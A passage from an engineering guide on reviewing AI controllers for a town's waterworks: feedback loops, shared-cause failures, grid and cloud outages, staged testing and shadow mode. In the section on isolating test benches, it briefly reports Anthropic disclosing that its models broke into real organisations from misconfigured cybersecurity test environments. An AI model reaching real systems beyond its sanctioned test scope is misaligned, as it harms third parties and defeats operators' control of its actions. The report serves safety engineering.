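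ENTSO-E's panel recommends that plants control the voltage wherever possible, absorbing more reactive power as the voltage rises. This would reverse the sign of one arrow and make the loop stabilising while the plants stay connected. Portugal already required wind and solar plants to help with voltage, and according to Bialek its grid had no voltage problem of its own before Spain's collapse brought it down. This fits the explanation, though it is only one comparison between two different grids.

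The panel also found that some plants changed their output so abruptly that the effect on voltage was comparable to that of a switching operation. An AI controller that cuts a solar plant's output in one jump when the price drops would have the same effect. Its reviewer should check how the jump affects voltage, even if the controller's specification covers only price and output.

### Models that learn from their own effects

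A loop can also run through training data and take months to complete. Suppose the town lets the AI controller set the pressure in the mains. At lower pressure, pipes leak less and taps deliver less, so the town uses less water. At the next retraining, the model learns to predict lower demand. The controller can then meet the predicted demand at a still lower pressure, which reduces use again. The loop is amplifying because all its arrows are pluses. Machine-learning researchers call a forecast performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts.

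Suppose a town uses 500 m³ of water an hour, and a laundry that accounts for 50 m³ of that closes. For each 10% fall in forecast demand, the controller lowers the pressure by 10%, which reduces use by 5%, or 25 m³ an hour. All percentages are of the original values.

| Retraining | Forecast demand |
|---|---|
| Before the laundry closes | 500 m³/h |
| First | 450 m³/h |
| Second | 425 m³/h |
| Third | 413 m³/h |
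| Fourth | 406 m³/h |
| Eventually | 400 m³/h |

Half of each change comes back at the next retraining. If a share a comes back each time, the total fall is

50 / (1 − a) = 50 / (1 − 0.5) = 100 m³ an hour

so only half of the fall is due to the laundry, and the controller has caused the rest.

If a reaches 1, the forecast never settles. This could easily happen. Friction in pipes rises roughly with the square of the flow, so a designer might reasonably have the controller lower the pressure by 20% for each 10% fall in demand. The forecast would then fall by another 50 m³ an hour at every retraining until the pressure hit a limit or someone complained.

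The usual checks would miss this because the forecast stays accurate. It predicts 400 m³ an hour and the town uses 400. Meanwhile, people on the hill get weak showers, and pressure in the mains falls closer to the level at which dirty water can seep in. Each new set of records also contains fewer days at normal pressure, so the model is trained on less evidence of what the town would use if the pressure went back up.

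Operators can be part of such a loop if the vendor treats every setpoint they accept as a correct example for training. In the exercise with wrong recommendations, operators accepted 80% of those that only the pressure gauge could expose. Training on those accepted setpoints would teach the next version to repeat the mistakes.

Acting on the pump-wear forecast can similarly remove the evidence of its errors. If technicians replace every pump it flags, nobody finds out which of those pumps would have kept running.

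Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, if a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs shape the system's future inputs. Whether or not the Act applies, the utility should ask the vendor which training records the AI's own actions have affected.

### Finding the loops on the map

The control structure already shows the loops made of commands and feedback. The team adds arrows for physical influences, such as the effect of pressure on leakage, and for anything that affects prices or training data. It then follows the arrows from each learned component's output. Every path that leads back to its starting point is a loop, and the team records its sign, delay and strength.

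The strength of a loop through the tank is the gain g, and the strength of a loop through retraining is the share of a change that comes back. If nobody knows the strength, the team can cut the loop at one point, put in a small change there, and measure what returns. For example, the company could measure how pressure affects use by lowering the pressure by 5% for a week while ignoring the forecast.

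| Loop in the town | Sign | Delay | Strength | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, AI controller, pumps, volume | Stabilising | Up to 30 min | g = 0.4 | Simulate with the longest delay |
| The same, with the well's controller running | Stabilising | Up to 30 min | g = 0.4 + 0.4 | Reduce the gains, then simulate both together |
| Forecast, pressure, recorded demand, forecast | Amplifying | One retraining | 0.5 | Simulate several retrainings in a row |
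| Recommendation, acceptance, training data, recommendation | Amplifying | One retraining | Unknown | Ask the vendor how it labels accepted setpoints |
| Electricity price, AI controller, pumps, electricity price | Stabilising | About a day | Almost zero | None, unless many other towns use the same controller |

Reviewers examine amplifying loops first. They then examine stabilising loops that have a delay of at least one step or share a process with another controller, because these can start to amplify. The remaining loops need only their entry in the table.

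To test a loop through the tank, the team connects the actual controllers to a simulated tank, sets the volume 100 m³ off target, and uses the longest delay. Each swing should be clearly smaller than the last. The team then repeats the run with every correction multiplied by 1.5 to check the margin for error. An AI controller with a gain of 0.4 just passes this second run, because its gain rises to 0.6, barely below the limit of 0.618. Shadow mode can't replace this test, because the controller's commands aren't carried out and so don't affect the tank.

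The sign of a learned controller's arrow can also change with conditions, so the team should repeat the test at several volumes, hours and prices, especially any that are rare in the training data.

### Fixing a loop

Lowering the gain is the simplest remedy, and it can make the tank settle sooner. With readings half an hour old and a total gain of 0.2, a deviation of 100 m³ falls to 80, 60, 40, 24, 12 and then 4 m³ over an hour and a half. The tank then overshoots by only 4 m³.

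The drawback of a lower gain is a weaker response to real changes in demand. If firefighters draw an extra 500 m³ an hour at a time of average demand, a controller with a gain of 0.2 doesn't fully match the increase until the tank is 625 m³ below its target. With a gain of 0.4, it would do so at about 310 m³ below. The fire button proposed earlier would solve this, since it could immediately add the extra 500 m³ an hour to the expected demand.

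Fresher readings also help. If the delay can't be removed, the controller can allow for it by taking the old reading, adding the water pumped since then and subtracting the water used. For this, the reading must have a time stamp, and the controller must use the measured flow instead of the last setpoint.

When two controllers act on the same tank, one should preferably control it and the other follow its commands. If the vendors won't agree to that, the company can have one controller adjust much less often than the other. The AI controller keeps its 15-minute step with a gain of 0.2, and the well's controller changes the well's flow only every two hours, after the AI controller has finished correcting. Both controllers also need the same target, or they will keep working against each other.

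A random delay suits devices that all respond to one signal, such as pumping stations that restart after a power cut. It is a bad choice for a controller that has to keep a process steady, because the controller then acts on older information, which lowers the highest safe gain.

For retraining, the company needs held-out data that the AI hasn't influenced. Developers normally set aside a random sample of records to test a model, but in the pressure example the AI has affected all of them. The town could instead run the mains at normal pressure for one week in each quarter, or always keep one district at that pressure. During that week the town would use 450 m³ an hour, while the model would predict 400, and the difference of 50 is the controller's effect. The company gives up its savings on leakage for that week. It also sets a minimum pressure in the local controller that retraining can't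 change.

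## Checking for shared dependencies and cascades

Several of the remedies so far rely on a backup, such as the fallback controller or the pressure gauge at the foot of the tank. A backup helps only if whatever stopped the main system doesn't also stop the backup. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail.

Suppose the town buys a second AI controller to take over if the first one fails. One cause could still defeat both.

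| What the controllers share | How both go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model | Both are copies, so both cut the flow during the same fire |
| Training data | Two vendors use the same town records, from which someone deleted every radio failure |
| Vendor | A faulty update reaches both on the same night |
| Cloud service | Both lose their demand forecast at once |
| Clock | The time server is an hour slow, so both expect the evening peak too late |
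| Sensor | The level sensor jams at 2,100 m³ |
| Setting | Both shut down after three dips in the mains voltage |

Running two copies of one model on separate servers protects against a server crash but not against a bad decision, because both copies make the same decision.

### The cost of a shared cause

Engineers often estimate this cost with the beta-factor model. Suppose each controller fails with probability Q, and a fraction β (beta) of those failures comes from causes that stop both. Then

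P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. If each controller fails on one evening in 1,000 and 10% of failures are shared, the result is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

| Shared failures (β) | Chance that both fail on a given evening | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,700 years |
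| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 250 years |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 27 years |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years |

So a 10% share makes a double failure about a hundred times as likely as it would be with independent controllers.

A third controller would hardly help if the shared causes stop all three, because the chance of losing every controller would stay at about one in 10,000. Making each controller twice as reliable would only halve that chance. Cutting β from 10% to 1% would reduce it about ninefold, so the town should usually spend its money on separating the controllers it has.

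### Finding a value for a learned controller

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, has a scoring method for hardware that gives a β of 1% to 10% for sensors. The score depends on factors such as how far apart the devices are and how much their designs differ. The method doesn't cover two models that have learned the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. They ran a million tests, and at least two versions failed in 1,255 of them, far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently. The programmers had worked separately but found the same cases difficult.

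Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both company and architecture differed. A second controller from another vendor may therefore be less independent of the first than the town expects.

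The 60% is not a value for β, because it is calculated only from questions that both models got wrong, and β depends on how often one model fails when the other does. Answering test questions is also very different from running pumps.

A utility can get more relevant evidence by running both controllers through the same simulated evenings. Suppose that in 10,000 evenings one controller fails 40 times, the other fails 50 times, and 12 of these failures fall on the same evenings. Independent controllers would have failed together on

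40 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.2 evenings

Each controller failed 45 times on average, so β is about 12/45, or 27%. But this estimate covers only the conditions someone thought to simulate. A small test can also miss shared failures. If β were 10%, a test with 30 failures would include no shared ones about 4% of the time.

Without such a test, a team could assume a β of 100% for bad decisions by two copies of one model, and at least 10% for two different models. These figures are judgements. A conventional controller is a better backup than a second AI because it shares no training with the first, but it may still use the same sensor or radio link.

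### Tracing dependencies through the town

The team lists everything that the AI controller, the fallback controller and the monitoring each need to work, including power supplies, clocks, login servers, telephone lines and the people who make repairs. The team then crosses out one item at a time and notes which functions would stop.

Suppose the fallback controller also receives the tank level by radio, and the pressure gauge's separate line to the control room belongs to the telephone company.

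| Crossed out | AI controller | Fallback controller | Monitoring | Manual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Lost | Lost | Pressure gauge only | Works |
| Radio link | Lost | Lost | Pressure gauge only | Works |
| Cloud forecast | Lost | Works | Works | Works |
| Login server | Works | Works | Works | Lost if the operator has to sign in again |
| Telephone company | Works | Works | No gauge, and no calls from the fire brigade | Works |
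| Electricity at the pumps | Lost | Lost | Works | Lost |

The radio link is the most serious unexpected dependency, because its failure would disable the fallback controller along with the AI. If the link's antenna is on the telephone company's mast, a single fault there could also cut off the gauge. The pumps would still work, but the operator would not know how full the tank was. A cable from the level sensor to the fallback controller would remove the controller's dependence on the radio link.

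The team should go through the list a second time, imagining that each item keeps working but supplies wrong values. For example, losing the time server might stop nothing, but a wrong time could let old readings pass the age check.

Next, the team checks how each loss affects systems outside the waterworks, and whether those effects in turn disrupt the waterworks. Suppose the whole town loses electricity at 18:00 with 2,000 m³ in the tank. At peak demand, the tank reaches the fire reserve at about 19:20 and is empty at 20:30. The telephone masts' batteries last two hours, so after 20:00 nobody can phone the technician who starts the pumps' diesel generator. The company can fix this by having the technician come without a call whenever the power has been off for 15 minutes.

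Another path might run through a local data centre that uses town water for cooling and hosts the AI's demand forecast. If the water supply fails, the data centre shuts down and the AI loses its forecast. The fallback controller can refill the tank without a forecast, so this loop does little harm unless the restart procedure requires the AI to be running. The team therefore also records the order in which the systems must restart.

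### Three dips in a minute

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid in Virginia without warning. The protective equipment was conventional, and no AI controller failed. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the event but doesn't name the state. PJM, the regional grid operator, places it in the utility Dominion's area.

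At about 19:00, a device that protects a 230 kV line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line within milliseconds, then reconnected it, as grids routinely do because many faults last only a moment. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. In 82 seconds the voltage dipped six times, to between 25% and 40% of normal, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time.

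Data centres have batteries or flywheels for such dips, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and after a set number, typically three in one minute, they switch to backup supply until someone reconnects them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW left the grid and stayed off for hours.

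The grid withstood the event. Its frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitors, which produce reactive power.

A data-centre owner who disconnects from the grid after three voltage dips is protecting expensive computers, and a utility that reconnects a line several times is trying to keep customers supplied. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between these two practices. Many owners had made the same choice, so they all disconnected at once.

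According to the times in NERC's review, no minute contained more than four dips, so a limit of five would have prevented this part of the loss. A limit of four would have delayed it by about five seconds. If the limits had varied, the load would have disconnected in smaller steps. A reviewer who finds a setting like this should ask how many neighbours use the same one, and what sequence of dips the local grid produces when a line fails. The town can ask its electricity company what sequence of dips would reach its own pump motors.

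PJM reports two more losses since then, of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026. In the July event, the first data centres to disconnect pushed the voltage up, and the high voltage made a second group disconnect. The same kind of amplifying feedback blacked out Spain, but in this case operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

### How three backups emptied one record

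The October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began in automation that AWS had duplicated for safety. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to a defect in conventional automation and describes no role for an AI controller.

DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. One program regularly writes a plan of which addresses to use, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one group fails. On the night of 19 October, two of them got in each other's way:

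1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran unusually slowly.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan to every address.
3. The slow copy, which didn't repeat its check, replaced the newer plan with its old one at DynamoDB's main regional address.
4. The fast copy cleaned up by deleting old plans, including the one that had just come back into force.

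That left the address record empty and the three copies unable to apply another plan. Engineers had to repair the system by hand.

The repair took just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. The system that manages AWS's rented servers had to check in with each physical machine every few minutes, and these check-ins needed DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the system had so many check-ins to renew that they timed out before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

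New servers then went into service before their network settings arrived. Automatic health checks marked healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of use, put it back when the next check succeeded, and then took it out again. The extra load slowed the checks and triggered automatic switchovers that removed more capacity. The connection errors ended after engineers turned off the switchovers.

The three copies protected AWS against the loss of a data centre, but the defect could occur only with at least two of them running. A town with a main and a standby AI server could have the same problem if both can write the pump-flow setpoint. The expiry time on setpoints prevents this only if it runs from when the server calculated the setpoint, not when it sent it.

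In a smaller failure that night, AWS's support site moved to another region as planned but then locked out legitimate customers. Its designers had prepared for the account system to stop responding, but it returned wrong data instead. The town's handover to the fallback controller has the same gap if it works only when the AI stops responding. In a second small failure, some customers in every AWS region couldn't query their databases because the software called a login service in Virginia. Even if a vendor says its product runs in another region, the team should ask for a test with the first region blocked.

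### Whether any review can foresee such accidents

AWS calls the collision between the two copies "an unlikely interaction". The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will keep having accidents of this kind however carefully people design and run them.

Perrow looked for two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another quickly, with little slack for stopping them. When a system has both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add interactions of their own. Perrow started from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and concluded that society should give up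 nuclear power.

Other researchers replied that some organisations do dangerous, complicated work with remarkably few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on US aircraft carriers. They pointed to constant training, overlapping checks, and crews that let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-accidents behind an apparently excellent safety record, and sided mostly with Perrow.

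System-safety researchers object to both schools. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the two confuse reliability with safety, since reliable parts can still combine dangerously and redundancy does little against a design error. They think engineers can make accidents less likely by designing better constraints and simpler interactions.

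Perrow's claim is hard to test, because a long safe period can always be put down to luck. The AWS outage fits the claim well, but only the first of the three data-centre losses does. Planning studies hadn't predicted the losses, according to NERC (2026), but NERC had published the cause of the first by January 2025, so preventing the next two required no foresight.

A reviewer can use Perrow's argument for slack without accepting that accidents are inevitable. Slack helps against faults that nobody has listed. For example, keeping more water in the tank gives the operator more time whatever has gone wrong. The team can compare the cost of the extra electricity with the cost of another safeguard, which would add interactions of its own.

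### What one operator cannot see

The town can trace its own dependencies, but it can't see that 40 other waterworks run the same model and receive updates on the same night. Thapa and colleagues point out that shared software and data can link organisations that have no physical connection, so a map of pipes and cables won't show the link.

Electricity companies have the same problem with data centres. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that NERC looked at about 33,300 MW of operating data-centre load and found that grid models couldn't predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance. A data centre's owner may know its own settings but has no reason to know that a nearby data centre uses the same ones.

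Several organisations could see more shared dependencies than a single operator can. A vendor knows where its model runs, and a cloud company knows which customers depend on one region, but both have commercial reasons not to disclose this. A grid operator can require a customer to share its settings before connecting it, and a regulator can compare settings across companies. Collecting this data in one place would also interest attackers, so a regulator could keep the details confidential and publish only how much load or how many towns share a setting.

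North America's grid authorities have started to do this. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert telling grid companies what to do about data centres and other computational loads, including collecting data on their settings (NERC, 2026). Companies face no penalty for ignoring these actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write mandatory standards. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* says the order could make data centres directly accountable for the first time. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM does not expect NERC's rules on staying connected through voltage dips until 2027.

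The draft rules could still miss a shared setting because they apply only to computational loads of 50 MW or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Twenty 49 MW data centres with the same setting would total 980 MW, and the rules would cover none of them.

The number of voltage dips a data centre must stay connected through also matters. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares the requirements of two utilities in PJM's area. Dominion wants data centres to stay connected through at least six automatic reconnection attempts. AEP asks them to stay connected through at least two voltage disturbances in a row, so a data centre that disconnects at the third could comply. PJM's September proposal specifies how quickly a data centre must return to normal consumption after a dip, but not how many dips it must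 stay connected through. In Texas, the new rules exempt many data centres that were already operating by November 2025, so these can keep their old settings.

As a more modest start for water utilities, a trade association or regulator could ask each utility which AI product it uses, which cloud region the product depends on and when it updates. Until someone does, the town can ask its vendor how many other utilities run the same version, and arrange to receive updates a week after they do.

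## Testing the whole system before it takes control

The town now has a long list of limits, alarms and handovers, most of which have not yet been implemented. The review team has to check that they work together, ideally without risking the town's water, so it brings the AI controller into service in six stages.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real control devices run a simulated process. In shadow mode, the AI receives live data and a computer records its commands, but nothing carries them out. Under limited control, the commands take effect inside a narrow operating envelope, the range of conditions and commands within which the company permits the AI to act.

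| Stage | Start when | Can reveal | Can't reveal | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The simulator has reproduced past disturbances | Growing swings; bad decisions in rare conditions | Faults in devices that the simulator leaves out | Fire; two controllers on one tank; repeated retraining |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Every simulated scenario stays within its limit | Queues, modes, time-outs and restarts in real devices | Errors in the simulated water | Frozen gateway; maintenance mode; old commands after a restart |
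| Shadow mode | Every safeguard has worked on the test bench | Late, missing or mislabelled live data; odd decisions | How the plant responds to the AI | Data faults that happen by themselves |
| Advice with approval | Engineers have explained every unsafe or puzzling command in the log | The plant's response to commands that operators accept | What happens when nobody checks | Wrong recommendations, in drills on a simulator |
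| Limited control | Operators catch wrong recommendations and take over in time | Feedback and handovers in the real plant | Behaviour outside the envelope | AI removed, at a quiet hour with a full tank |
| Wider control | The AI has stayed in its envelope through quiet and busy periods | Behaviour in other seasons and at lower tank levels | Emergencies that haven't happened yet | The same handover test after each widening |

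The team moves to the next stage once its starting condition is met, and the last stage leads to the decision on release. CISA recommends a similar order for the early stages, with quick, rough tests on dedicated equipment first, then more realistic tests with hardware in the loop, and tests on the live plant only after enough testing elsewhere. Thapa and colleagues point out that infrastructure runs continuously and leaves operators few opportunities to test, which is a good reason to find as many faults as possible on test equipment.

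### Turning a loss scenario into a test

A loss scenario already includes a starting state, a fault and a hazard to avoid. To turn it into a test, the team needs a way to cause the fault on purpose (fault injection) and a numerical threshold for judging whether the plant has passed.

| Fault | How to inject it | Starting state | Pass if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Make the gateway repeat its last reading | Just above 1,200 m³, pumps off, demand 800 m³/h | The tank stays above 900 m³ |
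| Lost link | Unplug the AI controller just after it sends a setpoint of zero | The same | The tank stays above 900 m³ |
| Rejected command | Put the local controller into maintenance mode, then send 1,000 | Pumps at 300 m³/h | An alarm names the mode within about two minutes |
| Sudden demand | Add 500 m³/h for firefighting | 2,000 m³, pumps at 300 m³/h, demand 800 m³/h | The pumps reach full flow within half an hour |
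| AI removed | Stop the server; in a second run, hang only the forecasting program | Pumps off, daytime demand | The fallback controller takes over, and the AI returns only when an operator agrees |

For stale data, the safeguard is the rule that rejects readings more than five minutes old and hands over to the fallback controller. The pumps then take another five minutes to speed up from zero to 1,000 m³ an hour, so they need four minutes to match demand. During those four minutes the tank loses about 27 m³. Its lowest point is

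1,200 − 800 × 5/60 − 27 ≈ 1,107 m³

The plant passes easily. The lost link is a different matter. The local controller hands over only after 20 minutes without a new setpoint, so the lowest point is

1,200 − 800 × 20/60 − 27 ≈ 907 m³

That is just 7 m³ above the fire reserve. A 20-minute time-out seemed sensible when the team checked the interface, because it allowed for a slightly late setpoint. Only a test of the whole system, starting from the lowest level the rules permit, shows how little water that time-out leaves. With a 16-minute time-out, the low point would be 960 m³.

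The team then repeats each test with one safeguard off. Without the age limit on readings, the comparison between reading and flow acts after 15 minutes, and the tank falls to a low of 973 m³. With both safeguards off, the tank drains to its reserve after 22 minutes unless someone intervenes. These runs show how much protection each safeguard provides by itself, which a successful test with everything on would not show.

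Faults can also coincide, and their effects depend on when in the 15-minute cycle they begin. Testing the five faults and their ten possible pairs at each of 15 starting minutes takes 225 runs. If each run covers three hours of plant time, a simulator running at 100 times normal speed finishes in about seven hours. Real devices run at normal speed, so the same tests would take four weeks. The team can use the simulator to find the worst runs and repeat only those on the bench.

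The bench must have no route to the real pumps, and unplugging the network cable is safer than relying on a setting. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports the AI company Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into real organisations from misconfigured test environments. Those were language-model agents in cybersecurity tests, not plant controllers, but a wrong network address could just as easily connect a simulated emergency to a working pump station.

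### How far to trust the simulator

In a research factory's heating network, engineers adjusted a simulator until its two-day electricity and gas totals were within 6% and 5% of the measured ones. They trained a controller on it by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns from a score. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) report in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* that the controller ran the real network stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation.

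A two-day total can look accurate because errors in the morning cancel errors in the evening. Several of the adjusted values also ended up at the edge of the range the engineers had allowed, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements. They add that manufacturers often don't disclose how their local controllers work, so people building a simulator may have to guess. This is the main reason to use the real local controller in bench tests.

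Simulators may be least accurate when things change fast. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compares a controller trained on a real hydraulic rig with one trained only in simulation. When the target force rose and fell once every two seconds, their errors were about equal, and a conventional controller with fixed settings did better than both. When it rose and fell twice a second, the simulation-trained controller's error was 14% larger than the rig-trained controller's. This result comes from one small machine, but emergencies in a water network tend to involve faster changes than normal operation does.

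In the town, a simulator that underestimates peak demand by 5% is off by 40 m³ an hour. Over the 24 minutes of the original lost-link test, that error adds up to 16 m³, more than twice the 7 m³ margin. The plant would pass the simulated test even though it would draw on the fire reserve in real operation.

Past disturbances give a better measure of the simulator's error than ordinary days. The team picks a few events that played no part in adjusting the simulator, such as a burst main, a pump failure and a power cut. It sets the simulator to the recorded state just before each event, feeds in the recorded demand and pump commands, and compares the lowest water level, the highest pressure and the time of each with the recorded values. The team should agree on an acceptable error before it sees the results.

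Many companies use a digital twin, a simulator updated with live data from the plant. A twin that corrects itself from the level sensor every 15 minutes will always look accurate, so the team has to switch off the corrections when checking it against past events. Suppose the tank fell to 1,060 m³ during last year's burst main, but the twin predicts 1,150 m³ without corrections. If this is the largest error in any of the events, the team subtracts 90 m³ from every simulated low point, which means the simulated level must stay above 990 m³ to pass. The lost-link test with the 16-minute time-out falls 30 m³ short, so the company raises the AI controller's lower limit from 1,200 to 1,230 m³.

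A physical model can expose mistaken assumptions that developers have built into a simulator. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US has connected a digital twin to a miniature replica of a water-reuse plant in Orange County, California, and the twin prompts the replica to change its flow. The replica has real equipment but doesn't supply anyone with water. Few towns could afford one. Its results would also need converting to full scale, because small tanks fill and empty on a different timescale from large ones.

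### Why shadow mode can't show feedback

Shadow mode is popular because the AI's commands have no effect, so it can be tested on real data with almost no risk. For the same reason, the main weakness of shadow mode is that it can't show how the infrastructure would respond to those commands.

Suppose the old automation keeps the tank near 2,000 m³ while the AI controller runs in shadow mode. At 17:00 demand is 800 m³ an hour, electricity is expensive, and the AI controller issues a command to pump 300. The old automation pumps 800. At 17:15 the reading is still 2,000 m³, so the AI controller issues the same command, and it keeps doing so until 20:00. Every command in the log is reasonable for a tank holding 2,000 m³.

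If the pumps had followed the controller's commands, the tank would have lost 125 m³ every quarter of an hour and fallen below 1,200 m³ by 18:45. The tank never actually fell that low, so the log contains no decisions made at that level. The log also can't show the swings a controller would cause by overcorrecting on readings that are half an hour old, because in shadow mode the old automation removes each deviation before the overcorrection can have any effect.

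*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in the cooling plants of large buildings. Researchers at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane trained a model on records from a conventional controller, which had used many of the same settings throughout. The model predicted energy use well, but its predictions often completely ignored the effect of its own commands. The average prediction error didn't reveal this. The researchers discovered it by checking the model's predictions for specific changes, such as making the cooling water half a degree Fahrenheit warmer, against what engineers expected. A reviewer can ask a vendor for the same kind of test.

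The town can also combine live data with a simulated tank. The AI controller receives the real demand, price and time, but its commands go to the simulated tank, and it receives that tank's level. This tests how the controller responds to the effects of its own commands without affecting the real pumps, though any error in the simulation also feeds back into the controller.

Shadow mode is still worth running for several weeks, because it exposes the AI to faults nobody thought to inject. If the radio link freezes one night, the team can see from the log what the AI controller would have done. The team should review the commands that differ most from the operators' choices, without assuming the operators were right.

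### How learned controllers have entered service

Google had its AI give advice on data centre cooling before letting it take control. From 2016, the system recommended settings, and staff decided whether to use them. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports savings of around 40% of the energy used for cooling. Operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and Google moved to direct control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes that move.

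The AI proposed new settings every five minutes. It discarded those it had low confidence in and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked them again. Operators could return to conventional rules at any time, and the system switched to them automatically if the AI broke a safety limit. Google also began with a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. It reported a 12% improvement in efficiency at the start and about 30% nine months later. These figures compare the plants with their own past performance, so other changes may explain part of the gain. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the safeguards were triggered, which would help a reviewer more than the savings figures.

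*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this as confirmed reinforcement learning because it lacks a public primary source. The label hardly matters for a safety review, because a learned model chose the commands either way. The survey does count the trials with Trane, but as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment.

Those trials were better designed because the learned controller and Trane's conventional one ran the cooling on alternate days, for three months at each of two sites, so both operated in similar weather. The developers report energy savings of 9% and 13% compared with the conventional controller, which Trane had tuned beforehand. The savings shrank in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was running near its maximum and there was less room to save energy.

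The developers left out the two hours after each change of controller so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's energy use. A safety reviewer would study those two hours first. The trials also showed that a safe range is hard to define. The learned controller had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the plant's condition, and the limits on commands sometimes conflicted, leaving no permitted command.

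Yokogawa, which makes control equipment, followed most of the six stages at a Japanese chemical plant, where operators set two valves on a distillation column by hand because conventional automation had failed to manage them. According to Yokogawa (2022), the AI was trained on a plant simulator. Engineers then checked it on past data, including periods when problems had occurred, and on live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. At first, operators typed in the AI's values themselves. It then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, with the plant's existing interlocks in place and a plan for AI malfunctions.

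Yokogawa (2023) claims that the controller went on to run stably for almost a year, that it used 40% less steam than manual control, and that the plant has formally adopted it. These claims come from the developer and its customer, with no outside check. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that, although operators had an off switch, they phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't expected. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, list the ability to take manual control among the things grid operators need before they accept a new tool. A company should also tell operators that they can take control without asking first.

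Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown. It later reported that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. The two statements may refer to different changes, but a reviewer would need to know how long each version ran.

The recent power grid research among these sources has been tested only in simulation. *RL2Grid* (2025) presents a set of test problems built with grid operators and finds that existing learning methods struggle with the uncertainty and hard physical limits of real grids. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, adds a shield that simulates each proposed action and blocks unsafe ones. Simple learned controllers without the shield proved brittle under stress, and a safety-only method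 was too cautious. Such a shield depends on its simulator, so the simulator needs the same check against past disturbances.

In June 2026, the vendor RLCore promoted a water-industry controller that keeps learning while it runs a plant. If the claim is accurate, the version that passed the tests starts to change as soon as it enters service. The town could let only a copy learn, and repeat the tests on that copy before it replaces the version in control.

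During the first weeks of limited control, the town can keep the tank above 1,800 m³. At peak demand, that protects the fire reserve even if an operator needs 65 minutes to take over. The company then lowers the limit in steps. In the heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied, the learned controller resumed automatically once temperatures were back in range. That was practical for an experiment, but the town should keep its rule that an operator must agree before the controller resumes.

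### What 90 clean days prove

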